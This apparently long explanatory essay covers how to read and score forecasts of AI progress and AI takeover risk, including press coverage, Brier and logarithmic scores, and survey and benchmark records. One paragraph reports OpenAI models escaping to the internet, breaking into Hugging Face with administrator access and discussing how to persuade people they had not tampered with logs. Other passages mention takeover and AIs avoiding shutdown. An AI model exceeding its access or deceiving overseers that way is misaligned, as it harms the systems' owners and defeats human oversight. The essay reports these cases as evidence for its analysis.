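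The January and November headlines both report a change of mind. "Rethinks", "I was seriously wrong" and 改口 (roughly, "changes his tune") would all work for a shift in either direction. The project's own readers also seem more interested in revisions. They gave 165 likes to the April post and 209 to the November one, but only 118 to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which said at the start that the dates hadn't changed much. The differences are small, and the blog may have gained subscribers by November. Still, if forecasts make news because they were revised, the press is biased against forecasts that don't change, and in 2026 most of those predicted late dates.

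### The case for covering early warnings

A journalist could defend the coverage by arguing that a risk can be news whatever the median forecast is. In February 2025, newspapers around the world reported on 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city. NASA's estimate of the chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 peaked at 3.1%. Few people objected to the coverage, although the asteroid was much more likely to miss. Christiano's lowest published estimate of the chance of losing control of AI within a year is 4%, and that would affect the whole world rather than one city.

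An early warning is also compatible with a late median. The invented forecaster whose median was 2035 also saw a one-in-five chance by the end of 2029. She isn't exaggerating if she warns people about that chance, and neither is a newspaper that prints her warning with the number.

The comparison with the asteroid fails in one respect. NASA calculated its figure from telescope observations, and new observations brought it close to zero within days. Christiano's figures are personal judgments that no such observations can settle. They are still worth reporting as one expert's opinion, because expert opinion is most of the available evidence about a risk without precedent.

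Christiano also has standing as an expert. He helped develop the standard method for training AI on human feedback, and he sits on the board that oversees OpenAI. Governments were already treating the subject as urgent. EU leaders had invited Hinton to Dublin, and the Trump administration had stopped Anthropic from releasing one of its most advanced models to the public.

The speakers could also point to events in 2026, including incidents as well as the mathematics and METR's report. Sanganee describes one incident that Christiano used, in which OpenAI models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They gained administrator access and discussed how to convince people that they hadn't tampered with the logs. A newspaper that ignored a warning from these people that year would have been failing its readers, so B.T. was right to run the story,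 though its headline was at fault.

### Whether early dates are still a minority view

Whether early dates are a minority view among experts depends on the event being forecast and on how sure someone must be to count as holding that view. The November headlines could lead a reader to conclude that most experts now expect disaster by 2030.

A forecast of even odds of an AI takeover by the end of 2029 is almost certainly more alarming than most experts' views. Even the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for AGI, which would usually have to come before a takeover. The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%.

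AGI by about 2030 is a much more common forecast. The midpoint of Metaculus forecasts was late 2030 at the start of summer. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These groups are large or influential, but they aren't a majority of AI researchers, whose last widely quoted midpoint was 2047.

The claim that powerful AI merely has a serious chance of arriving early was never far from mainstream opinion. In 2023, the researchers' average forecast was about a 15% chance of high-level machine intelligence by the end of 2029.

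All of those surveys came before the autumn. Mowshowitz writes that METR's report moved many people toward earlier dates, and a later roundup by Mowshowitz lists among them the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. The same roundup has a section headed "There Are Many Skeptics". Public changes of mind are a biased sample, as headlines are, because people announce that they have changed their forecast and seldom announce that they haven't. Until someone surveys a large group again, claims about what "most experts now think" can rest only on surveys from the summer or earlier.

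### Checks on a headline

The five questions about event, deadline, probability, condition and speaker apply to headlines as well as speeches. But newspapers introduce errors that a speaker can't, and readers can catch most of them with a few quick checks.

1. Follow the link. B.T. credits the Telegraph, and the Telegraph's story leads back to a lecture whose opening words are public. Two steps are enough to find out that Hinton didn't originate the three years.
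2. When an article names two experts, see whether one of them is repeating the other. The word "also" in Daily The Patriot's article turned a single forecast into a consensus.
3. Compare the headline's verb with the verbs in the text. If the headline has "will" and every sentence below it has "may", trust the sentences.
4. Search the article for the headline's number. If it isn't there, as with B.T.'s three years, an editor probably took it from somewhere else.
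5. Ask what a percentage is a percentage *of*. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) is about an online essay by the AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic. The headline has a number and a year, but the article's summary lists threats to human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods. A 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of mass unemployment are very different forecasts, and only the essay itself can show which one he made.
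6. Look for a missing "unless". The headline of The Brussels Times' *Skype co-founder fears human exctinction due to AI* (2026), misspelling included, has no condition. The first sentence of the article does: Jaan Tallinn thinks AI could lead to extinction within a few years *unless governments act*. He also co-founded a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, which is a better reason to listen to him than Skype.
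7. Don't add a deadline to a number that lacks one. Axios lists estimates of doom from several famous people, including about 20% from Elon Musk and 99.99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and gives no year for either. Musk's 20% isn't twice Christiano's 10%, because Christiano was talking about the next twelve months.
8. Find out what a year in a title stands for. In *AI 2027* it was the authors' most likely year. The same team's *AI 2040*, from July 2026, is a plan to *delay* superintelligence until 2040, and a reader who took the new title for a new forecast would think that the team had become thirteen years more relaxed.

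## Scoring a claim about a date

Once readers have worked out what a forecaster claims, they can save the claim and grade it later. This is harder when the claim is a probability. If Christiano gives an event a 15% chance, his number may be right whether or not the event happens. Weather forecasters have long had the same problem with a 30% chance of rain, and their methods work for AI too.

There are four steps:

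1. Write down the claim, the day the person made it and any conditions.
2. Decide what would count as its coming true, before anyone knows the answer.
3. When the deadline passes, turn the probability and the outcome into a score.
4. Compare that score with what a simple rule, such as assuming that recent trends continue, would have earned.

### Writing the claim down

Here is a possible record of the forecast that Lifland and colleagues published in November 2026:

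| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of the claim | November 10, 2026 |
| Event | A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists |
| Deadline | December 31, 2027 |
| Probability | "Likely", read as more than 50% |
| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| True if | By June 2028, a leading company or an outside investigator reports that the company's AI had matched the best human research team by the deadline |
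| No grade if | A law or an agreement stops the leading companies from training stronger models for three months or more |

The last two rows are invented because the forecasters leave them open. The forecasters define an SAR by a choice that a company *would* make, but no company has to make that choice or announce it. Another reader might pick a stricter sign. Either is fine if the reader picks it now, because by 2028 readers will already favor an answer and may pick a sign that supports it.

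The date of the claim matters because forecasters change their minds. If the Automated Coder arrives in 2028, Kokotajlo's admirers can quote his mid-2028 median from the AI Futures Project's April update, and his critics can quote his late-2029 median from December. It's fairer to grade both forecasts, each as his view at the time.

Readers also need to decide in advance how to count partial successes. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, has a success rate of 48% if partial successes count for nothing and 57% if they count for half. Neither figure reflects how difficult the predictions were, and anyone can get 100% by making only easy ones, such as that AI companies will release new models next year.

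### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the most common score in 1950. It is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever did happen:

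Logarithmic score = −ln(*p*) if the event happens, or −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't

Lower is better here too, but the score has no upper limit. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

Suppose Nadia gives an event a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and Omar gives it 10%.

| | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |
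| Omar's Brier score | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Nadia's logarithmic score | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Omar's logarithmic score | 2.30 | 0.11 |

Nadia gets the same score whether or not the event happens. Omar's Brier score is better than hers by 0.24 if it doesn't happen and worse by 0.56 if it does. Her forecast would therefore earn the better average Brier score if the true chance of the event were above 30%. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 27%.

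Both scores are proper scoring rules, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, value because they encourage honest forecasting. For the Brier score, the proof that honesty pays is short. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is

*q* × (1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*) × *p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q* × (1 − *q*)

Her statement affects only the term (*p* − *q*)², which is smallest when she states *q*.

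The distance between the probability and the outcome, without the square, doesn't have this property. Someone who believes the risk is 10% but states a probability *p* would expect a score of 0.1 × (1 − *p*) + 0.9 × *p*, or 0.1 + 0.8*p*, which is lowest when she states 0%. Grading AI warnings this way would give everyone who saw a small risk a reason to report none.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasts of a rare disaster, even when one probability is ten times the other. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The logarithmic score is therefore better for small risks, though a single overconfident forecast can ruin a long and otherwise good record.

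### How much a quiet year proves

Suppose 2027 ends and the event hasn't happened. Omar had given that outcome 90% and Nadia had given it 50%, so the evidence favors him by

90% ÷ 50% = 1.8 to 1

If the event does happen, it favors her by

50% ÷ 10% = 5 to 1

Statisticians call these figures likelihood ratios. They contain the same information as the logarithmic scores, since Nadia's and Omar's scores after a quiet year differ by 0.59, which is the logarithm of 1.8.

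After a quiet year, a reader who trusted the two equally at the start should be 64% confident that Omar had the better forecast (1.8 ÷ 2.8). That is a modest shift, too small to justify announcing in January 2028 that Nadia was wrong. If the event happens, the reader should be 83% confident in Nadia (5 ÷ 6). Across unrelated questions like this one, Omar would need five quiet outcomes to reach odds of about 20 to 1, while Nadia would need only two events.

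Most of Christiano's forecasts are much lower than Nadia's, so quiet years count against them even less. This is how far the evidence would favor a skeptic who had said 0%:

| Christiano's forecast | Evidence for the skeptic if nothing happens |
|---|---|
| 4% within one year | 1.04 to 1 |
| 15% within three years | 1.18 to 1 |
| "Something like a coin flip" within three years, if companies go as fast as possible | 2 to 1, but only if they do go that fast |

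If people are still in control in September 2027, then, we will have learned almost nothing about whether 4% was the right number.

The same arithmetic works for a forecasting model. In August 2026, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup that the team inferred from METR's report three months later. If the inference is right, the evidence would favor a rival model that had given the speedup a 20% chance by more than five to one.

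### Deadlines that have not come

A forecast whose deadline has not passed should be graded "open". *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this for a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. Of eight verdicts, it lists two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

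People often grade only the forecasts that have been settled, which biases the result. A forecast that something will happen *by* 2030 can come true at any time before the deadline, but it can't fail until the deadline passes. Suppose someone makes ten such forecasts in 2026, and three have come true by the end of 2027. Counting only those gives a record of three out of three, even if the other seven later fail. The grader has to either wait for the deadline or compare the number that have come true so far with the number expected by now from the forecaster's own probabilities.

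If the forecaster gave a whole curve, a reader can grade the early part of it. The invented forecaster whose median was 2035 also gave the event a 29% chance by the end of 2030. If 2030 ends quietly, her median is still five years away, but the 29% already has a Brier score of 0.08. Compared with a skeptic who gave 3% by the same date, she is behind by

97% ÷ 71% = 1.4 to 1

She also gave 4% by 2027, 10% by 2028 and 20% by 2029. These don't count as three more failures, because an event that hasn't happened by 2030 can't have happened by any earlier date.

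### Comparing with a simple baseline

A score of 0.15 could be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones. A baseline shows which. The reader scores a simple rule on the same questions and calculates

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's average score ÷ baseline's average score)

Suppose a forecaster averages 0.15 on twenty questions about AI progress, where lower is better, and simply extending last year's trends would have averaged 0.18. Her score is 17% lower, so her skill is 17% and her expertise added something. If extending the trends had averaged 0.12, her skill would be −25%, and readers would have been better off relying on the trends than on her forecasts.

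But a grader can usually extend more than one trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of five hours and twenty minutes. A year later, the horizon would be about 37 hours at METR's slower doubling time of 131 days, and about 92 hours at its faster one of 89 days. A forecast of 60 hours could look too bold or too timid, depending on which trend the grader used. So the grader should choose the baseline before the result is in, along with everything else.

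Extending a trend is also not a neutral forecast, because it assumes that progress won't speed up or slow down. Todd calculated in March 2025 what a "continuation of trend" would mean for the end of 2026, and the figures turned out too low. When progress outpaces the trend, forecasters can beat this baseline only by predicting faster progress.

Baselines are of little use for scoring forecasts of an AI takeover. A takeover has never happened, so the obvious baseline is to forecast 0% every year. That baseline gets a perfect Brier score each year until a takeover happens, and anyone who forecasts a higher probability scores worse until then. It therefore makes sense to judge forecasters on the smaller events that should come first.

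### Earlier milestones and the pace ratio

If a forecaster describes the road to a distant event, a reader can compare the dates of the early steps with what happened. The comparison gives a pace ratio:

Pace ratio = predicted time ÷ actual time

If a forecaster expected a milestone in 12 months and it took 16, her pace ratio is 12/16, or 75%. Dividing the time she expects her remaining milestones to take by 75% gives a rough correction. Todd's rule of thumb is that AI company leaders' "six months" has turned out to mean six to 18 months, a pace ratio of 33% to 100%.

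Lifland and Kokotajlo used this method on *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of that year. When they published the scenario, the start of 2027 was 21 months away and the end of the year 33 months away. At their February 2026 estimate of the pace, 65%, the 21 months become

21 ÷ 0.65 = 32 months

| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
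|---|---|---|
| As written | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

The correction assumes that the pace stays the same, but one year's ratio was a poor guide to the next. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the range for the 65% pace to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, the team judged that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario.

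The ratio also depends on how the grader averages. When Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped their predictions by subject and averaged the groups, they got between 58% and 66%. Averaging the predictions one by one gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures were higher because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, where progress had mostly matched the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the grouped figure, arguing that computing power matters less than what AI can do with it. One reason to take their choice seriously is that it made their own scenario look less accurate.

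A good pace ratio can still be weak evidence about danger. *AI 2027* predicted OpenAI's 2025 revenue quite well, at $18 billion a year against an actual figure of about $20 billion, but a company can sell that much software whether or not the software would ever resist its owners. A commenter under Lifland and Kokotajlo's post noted that capability predictions are graded strictly, while nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned" (has the goals its developers intended) until something goes badly wrong.

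Likelihood ratios test whether a milestone is relevant. If concerned people and skeptics gave it the same probability, the result can't favor either side. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would beat humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. If it happens, the evidence favors the skeptics by only 1.02 to 1, which would hardly help anyone choose between the skeptics' 0.12% chance of a catastrophe and the concerned group's 20%. An AI that copied itself and avoided shutdown would be far more informative, because the two groups disagreed more about whether that would happen.

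### Ways to get the grade wrong

Vague wording makes it easier for a grader to count a forecast as correct. *AI 2027* said that models would be "frequently updated", which could mean either frequent releases or frequent retraining. Lifland and Kokotajlo counted the prediction as right because companies were releasing models more often. A commenter under their post had taken it to mean retraining every day or week, and would have given it a B or B-minus.

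Definitions can also change after a forecast is made. *AI 2027* published a graph with an error in its curve for coding time horizons. AI progressed at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against a typical path from the model the forecasters had meant to plot, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. A strict grader would use 0.66, since the published curve was the public claim. The 1.04 figure is more useful for judging whether the underlying model works. Critics change definitions too, for instance by deciding, after an AI passes a test they once thought required real intelligence, that it never did.

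Another mistake is to treat connected questions as separate evidence. Suppose Nadia gives 50% and Omar 10% to each of ten AI milestones, and all ten happen. If the milestones were unrelated, the evidence would favor Nadia by 5¹⁰ to 1, or nearly ten million to one. But if all ten depended on whether one training method worked, they would count as roughly one correct forecast, and the ratio would be closer to 5 to 1. Many AI forecasts are connected in this way, because faster chips or better algorithms improve results on dozens of tests at once.

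People are tempted to remember only the forecasts that came true. After the 2008 financial crisis, newspapers celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. Lerch and colleagues used a simulation to show why this is a bad way to find good forecasters. They took the best possible forecasts and added a large constant error to each, to represent an "extremist" who always predicts extreme outcomes. Across all cases, the extremist was off by 2.51 on average, compared with 0.64 for the best forecaster. In the cases with the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist was off by only 1.16 and the best forecaster by 1.35, so someone who checked only those cases would have chosen the extremist.

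*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate the probability of a catastrophe if they know that people will check their work only after one happens, since nobody grades a false alarm. They may also fear being punished for staying quiet. Lerch and colleagues cite the 2009 earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy. A court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and they were not cleared until years later.

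### People who called it

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, found the same pattern among real forecasters. In economists' forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal* and in two laboratory experiments, people who had correctly predicted an extreme event tended to be worse forecasters overall. The economist Sung Won Sohn was among the few to foresee a period of high inflation. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, he credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

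The reason is that careful people seldom make extreme forecasts. People who overreact to a single sign, such as a busy jeans factory, make them often and are sometimes right. Imagine 80 careful forecasters and 20 wild ones. A crash comes, and 5% of the careful forecasters and half of the wild ones had predicted it. That makes 4 careful forecasters and 10 wild ones, so 10 of the 14 correct forecasters are wild, although wild forecasters are only a fifth of the total.

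This is a good reason not to trust someone's forecast of a takeover just because they predicted AI's success in mathematics early, since they may predict everything early. But Lerch and colleagues note that the effect disappears when outcomes are fairly predictable, because the best forecasters then predict extreme events too. If AI progress follows steadier trends than inflation does, an early call is better evidence of skill. Another limit is that the economists gave single numbers. Someone who gives probabilities can warn of an unlikely event without predicting that it will happen, and a full record of those probabilities includes the false alarms that Denrell and Fang worry about.

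The finding is also about averages, so a forecaster who makes extreme predictions and has a bad record can still be right about AI. In any case, the solution is to look up how the forecaster's other predictions turned out.

### Huang against Hinton

In September 2026, Ezra Klein asked Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, on his podcast about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of disaster from AI. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Huang said of Hinton, "All of his predictions have been wrong." Three weeks later, Hinton replied in *The Guardian* that he was pointing to a serious risk and wasn't predicting anything specific.

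Huang can't fairly count this estimate as a wrong prediction. Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, so the deadline is far away. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) describes the event as societal collapse, which is much broader, so it is also unclear which outcome a grader should check for.

Suppose the deadline did pass without a disaster. The evidence would favor someone who had said 1% over someone who had said 10% by

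99% ÷ 90% = 1.1 to 1

It would take more than thirty such outcomes on unrelated risks to reach 20 to 1. A weather forecaster can collect that many in about a month. Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would be left to record that the warnings were right. People can grade extinction warnings only if extinction hasn't happened, so the published record will always make such warnings look bad. Hinton made a related point when he said that "you don't get a second chance".

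Huang's other complaint, that the 10% is "not grounded on science", is stronger. Hinton partly agrees, since he has called such figures a wild guess. But a guess can still be well or badly calibrated, and Huang's confidence that the risk is negligible isn't based on a measurement either. The best way to challenge a 10% warning is to dispute the reasons for it. If someone showed, for example, that training can't give AI systems goals of their own, forecasters should lower the number sharply without waiting decades to see what happens.

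But if Hinton predicted nothing specific, he can't claim successes either. In the same interview, he recalled that people used to find the idea of AI agents going rogue and communicating among themselves far-fetched. "And it's all happened," he said. To count that as a successful forecast, a reader would need to find where he made it, what probability he gave and by when he expected it to happen. By the same standard, Huang would have to list "all" of the predictions and show that each deadline had passed.

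Hinton also said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. This is an argument about what to do, and the exact number often doesn't matter for that, since most people would refuse to board at 1% too. The comparison is less helpful for weighing the downsides of slowing AI down. Someone who skips a bus can catch the next one, but slowing AI down could delay new medicines and might let a rival get ahead, so a person could accept Hinton's 10% and still want to keep going.

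### Warnings that people act on

A warning can look wrong because people acted on it. Suppose an engineer says that a dam has a 30% chance of failing this winter if the reservoir stays full, and a 1% chance if the operator lowers the water. The operator lowers it because of the warning, and the dam holds. A grader who scores the 30% as a false alarm is penalizing the engineer for a warning that worked. Only the 1% forecast gets a score, because the reservoir didn't stay full.

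The 30% forecast then can't be scored, but there can still be evidence about it. Inspectors can look for cracks in the spring. Similarly, if AI companies held back a powerful system because of a warning, researchers could study it in isolation to see whether it deceived them or tried to escape. They could also check what the warning implied about the months before anyone acted.

This gives failed forecasters an excuse, since anyone can claim that their warning prevented the disaster. A reader should accept it only if the forecaster named the necessary action beforehand and somebody took it in time. If AI companies continue at full speed until November 2029 and no takeover happens, Christiano can't use this excuse for his coin-flip forecast. If governments force a real slowdown in 2027, that forecast can't be scored. His 15% forecast can be scored in either case, because it has no conditions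 and so already includes the chance that people listen.

Whether the action was worth taking needs a separate grade. Huang told Klein that talk of doom does harm by itself, for instance by scaring young people away from college, and a fair accounting would include such costs. A precaution pays off on average if

probability of the disaster × share of the risk it removes × loss > cost of the precaution

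Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of a disaster and cost 0.5% as much as the disaster itself. It is worth taking if the chance of disaster is above 1%. A forecaster who said 10% when the right figure was 2% would score poorly for accuracy, but people who took the precaution because of that forecast would still have been right to do so. If the precaution cost 6% as much as the disaster, it would not be worth taking even if the 10% forecast were correct.

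## Checking the record of surveys and panels

The groups that put AGI around the middle of the century also forecast smaller things, such as test scores, company revenue and the solution of famous problems. Many of those forecasts can now be graded. Progress was faster than forecast more often than it was slower, but some of the largest misses look different after checking what starting figures the forecasters had and when the forecasts were graded.

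### Single tasks in the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts asks researchers about particular tasks as well as about machines that can do everything. The 2023 survey included 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a Millennium Prize problem. A task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year if it chose to. This makes some tasks, such as playing Angry Birds, hard to grade, because labs don't announce what they could have achieved with a year's work.

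| Survey | Task | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 32 milestones | Various dates | About right overall by 2023, in one magazine's judgment |
| 2023 | Fine-tune a language model without help | At least 50% by 2028 | Probably by the end of 2025 |
| 2023 | Build a payment website from scratch | At least 50% by 2028 | No formal test |
| 2023 | Solve a Millennium Prize problem | More than ten years away | 2026 |
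| December 2024 | Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | 2026 |

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's answers after ChatGPT came out. AI had started writing high school essays but still couldn't handle laundry or Angry Birds. The magazine found it hard to reach any overall verdict except "just right". Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. These verdicts are compatible because the 2016 survey covered games and robots as well as language, so slow progress on laundry can offset fast progress on essays.

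The 2022 survey is harder to use. AI Impacts repeated 18 of the 2016 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the researchers' dates for 15 of them had moved later. This may be partly because AI Impacts kept every old task on the list, including any that AI had arguably achieved already, and asked how many years remained, so respondents couldn't give a date in the past. Between 2022 and 2023, dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks that both surveys included. The average shift across all 32 was one year earlier.

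The evidence on fine-tuning comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning an old language model. By the end of 2025, the best AI's average score across these problems was slightly above the human reference level. An average doesn't prove that AI could do the fine-tuning problem well, but it suggests that the 2028 forecast was too late.

The mathematics forecast was off by far more. In December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to take about thirty years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. AI did it in less than two. Todd dates the first apparent solution to September 2026. In November, after Todd's post, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz reported.

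A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early solution. If a researcher thought the yearly chance was constant, her probability for the first two years was

1 − 0.5^(2/30) = 4.5%

If someone had said 20%, the evidence would now favor them by more than four to one. That result is clear, but it comes from a single kind of event.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, did somewhat better on a similar question. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) dates the answers to August and September 2025. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. The experts disagreed a lot, with a quarter giving 3% or lower for 2027 and a tenth giving about 45% or higher. Todd, who is on the panel, had said 7%, which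 he now calls "woefully off".

The panelists' written explanations help show what went wrong. One mathematician wrote that AI could apply known techniques, but that the results would be very easy for top mathematicians. Another panelist thought the Riemann hypothesis was especially well suited to exploration with AI. Many who gave low numbers relied on the prize's rules, which require at least two years between publication and award. They were partly forecasting how long the award process would take, so their low numbers are weaker evidence of their view of AI than they seem.

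### Test scores

Most of the other graded forecasts are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, known as the XPT, provides some of the oldest. Its participants stopped updating their forecasts on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that they had given to what later happened:

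| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups were too slow, and the superforecasters were slower. If the four questions were unrelated, the evidence would favor the experts by

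(21.4 ÷ 9.3) × (25 ÷ 7.2) × (43.5 ÷ 20.1) × (8.6 ÷ 2.3) = 65 to 1

But all four depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so the true figure is much closer to the two-to-one or four-to-one ratio for a single question.

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025 what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* has the final results:

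| Measure | Level in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human reference) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
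| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These people weren't typical of AI researchers. AI Digest found most of them through X and its newsletter. Half of the group expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

The FrontierMath forecast was almost perfect partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model in the middle of the survey, with a score of about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this score already beat the median forecast of the people who had answered before the announcement. The people who answered afterwards overreacted and guessed somewhat too high. The two groups' errors offset each other, so the combined forecast was within a percentage point of the right answer.

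The Cybench miss was partly the organizers' fault. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had measured 45%. Respondents who added a year's progress to the lower figure would tend to guess too low.

AI Digest also asked about risk levels under OpenAI's safety framework, and these questions come closest to asking about dangerous AI. The median forecaster gave a 65% chance that the level for autonomy, which covers abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown, would rise from low to medium, and a 60% chance that the level for cybersecurity would rise. Both rose. The median forecast that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high was 30%. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the weapons question ungraded because OpenAI had replaced the framework. Epoch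 AI's final table grades it "yes" because GPT-5.2 seems to have met the old standard. That is reasonable, but leaving the question ungraded, as expected in May, would remove one miss from the forecasters' record.

LEAP's benchmark forecasts were mostly much too slow. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of the experts expected it to reach 90%. According to Todd, AI reached 94% in September 2026, more than four years before the deadline. These figures cover the benchmark's first three tiers and aren't comparable with scores on its much harder fourth tier.

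The forecasts for coding went out of date even faster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Superforecasters disagreed widely about 2030, and a quarter of them expected at least 60%.

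The five-year miss is less striking than it sounds because this version of the test had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, or 33%. A commenter under the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems. So GPT-5.2 added only two to the number that some AI could already solve. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, but LiveCodeBench Pro changes its problems over time, so the two scores may come from different sets and shouldn't go on one trend line.

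### A forecast that was below the trend

METR's time horizon is the clearest way to compare LEAP's three groups, because each group forecast it for the same date. In its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the longest software tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20.

| Group | Horizon by the end of 2026 | Year it reaches eight hours |
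|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast for December, with more than seven months to go, and nearly reached the other two forecasts.

A simple baseline would have done better. Take METR's slower estimate of the trend, a doubling every 131 days, and extend it over the 255 days from April 20 to the end of the year:

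1.5 × 2^(255 ÷ 131) = 5.8 hours

METR measured that trend at 50% success, and the 80% horizon may not grow at exactly the same pace, but all three groups were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown. On the same trend, the horizon would reach eight hours in early March 2027, before the superforecasters' date of 2028 and about a decade before the public's date of 2037. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of 2026 and thought in October that this was on track.

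This fits the institute's review of the XPT. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical member, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. These results cover 38 questions on many subjects. Some were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and assuming no change is hard to beat on those questions.

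The same participants were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. So low expectations of technology in general don't fully explain why the participants forecast slow AI progress.

### Revenue, work and jobs

Forecasters also underestimated how fast AI companies' sales would grow. The AI Digest respondents expected $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Here too, the survey gave them an old starting figure of $4.7 billion, although OpenAI and Anthropic together had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But even someone who started from $6.4 billion and expected sales to triple would have guessed too low, at $19.2 billion, because sales grew almost fivefold.

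The next year went the same way. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

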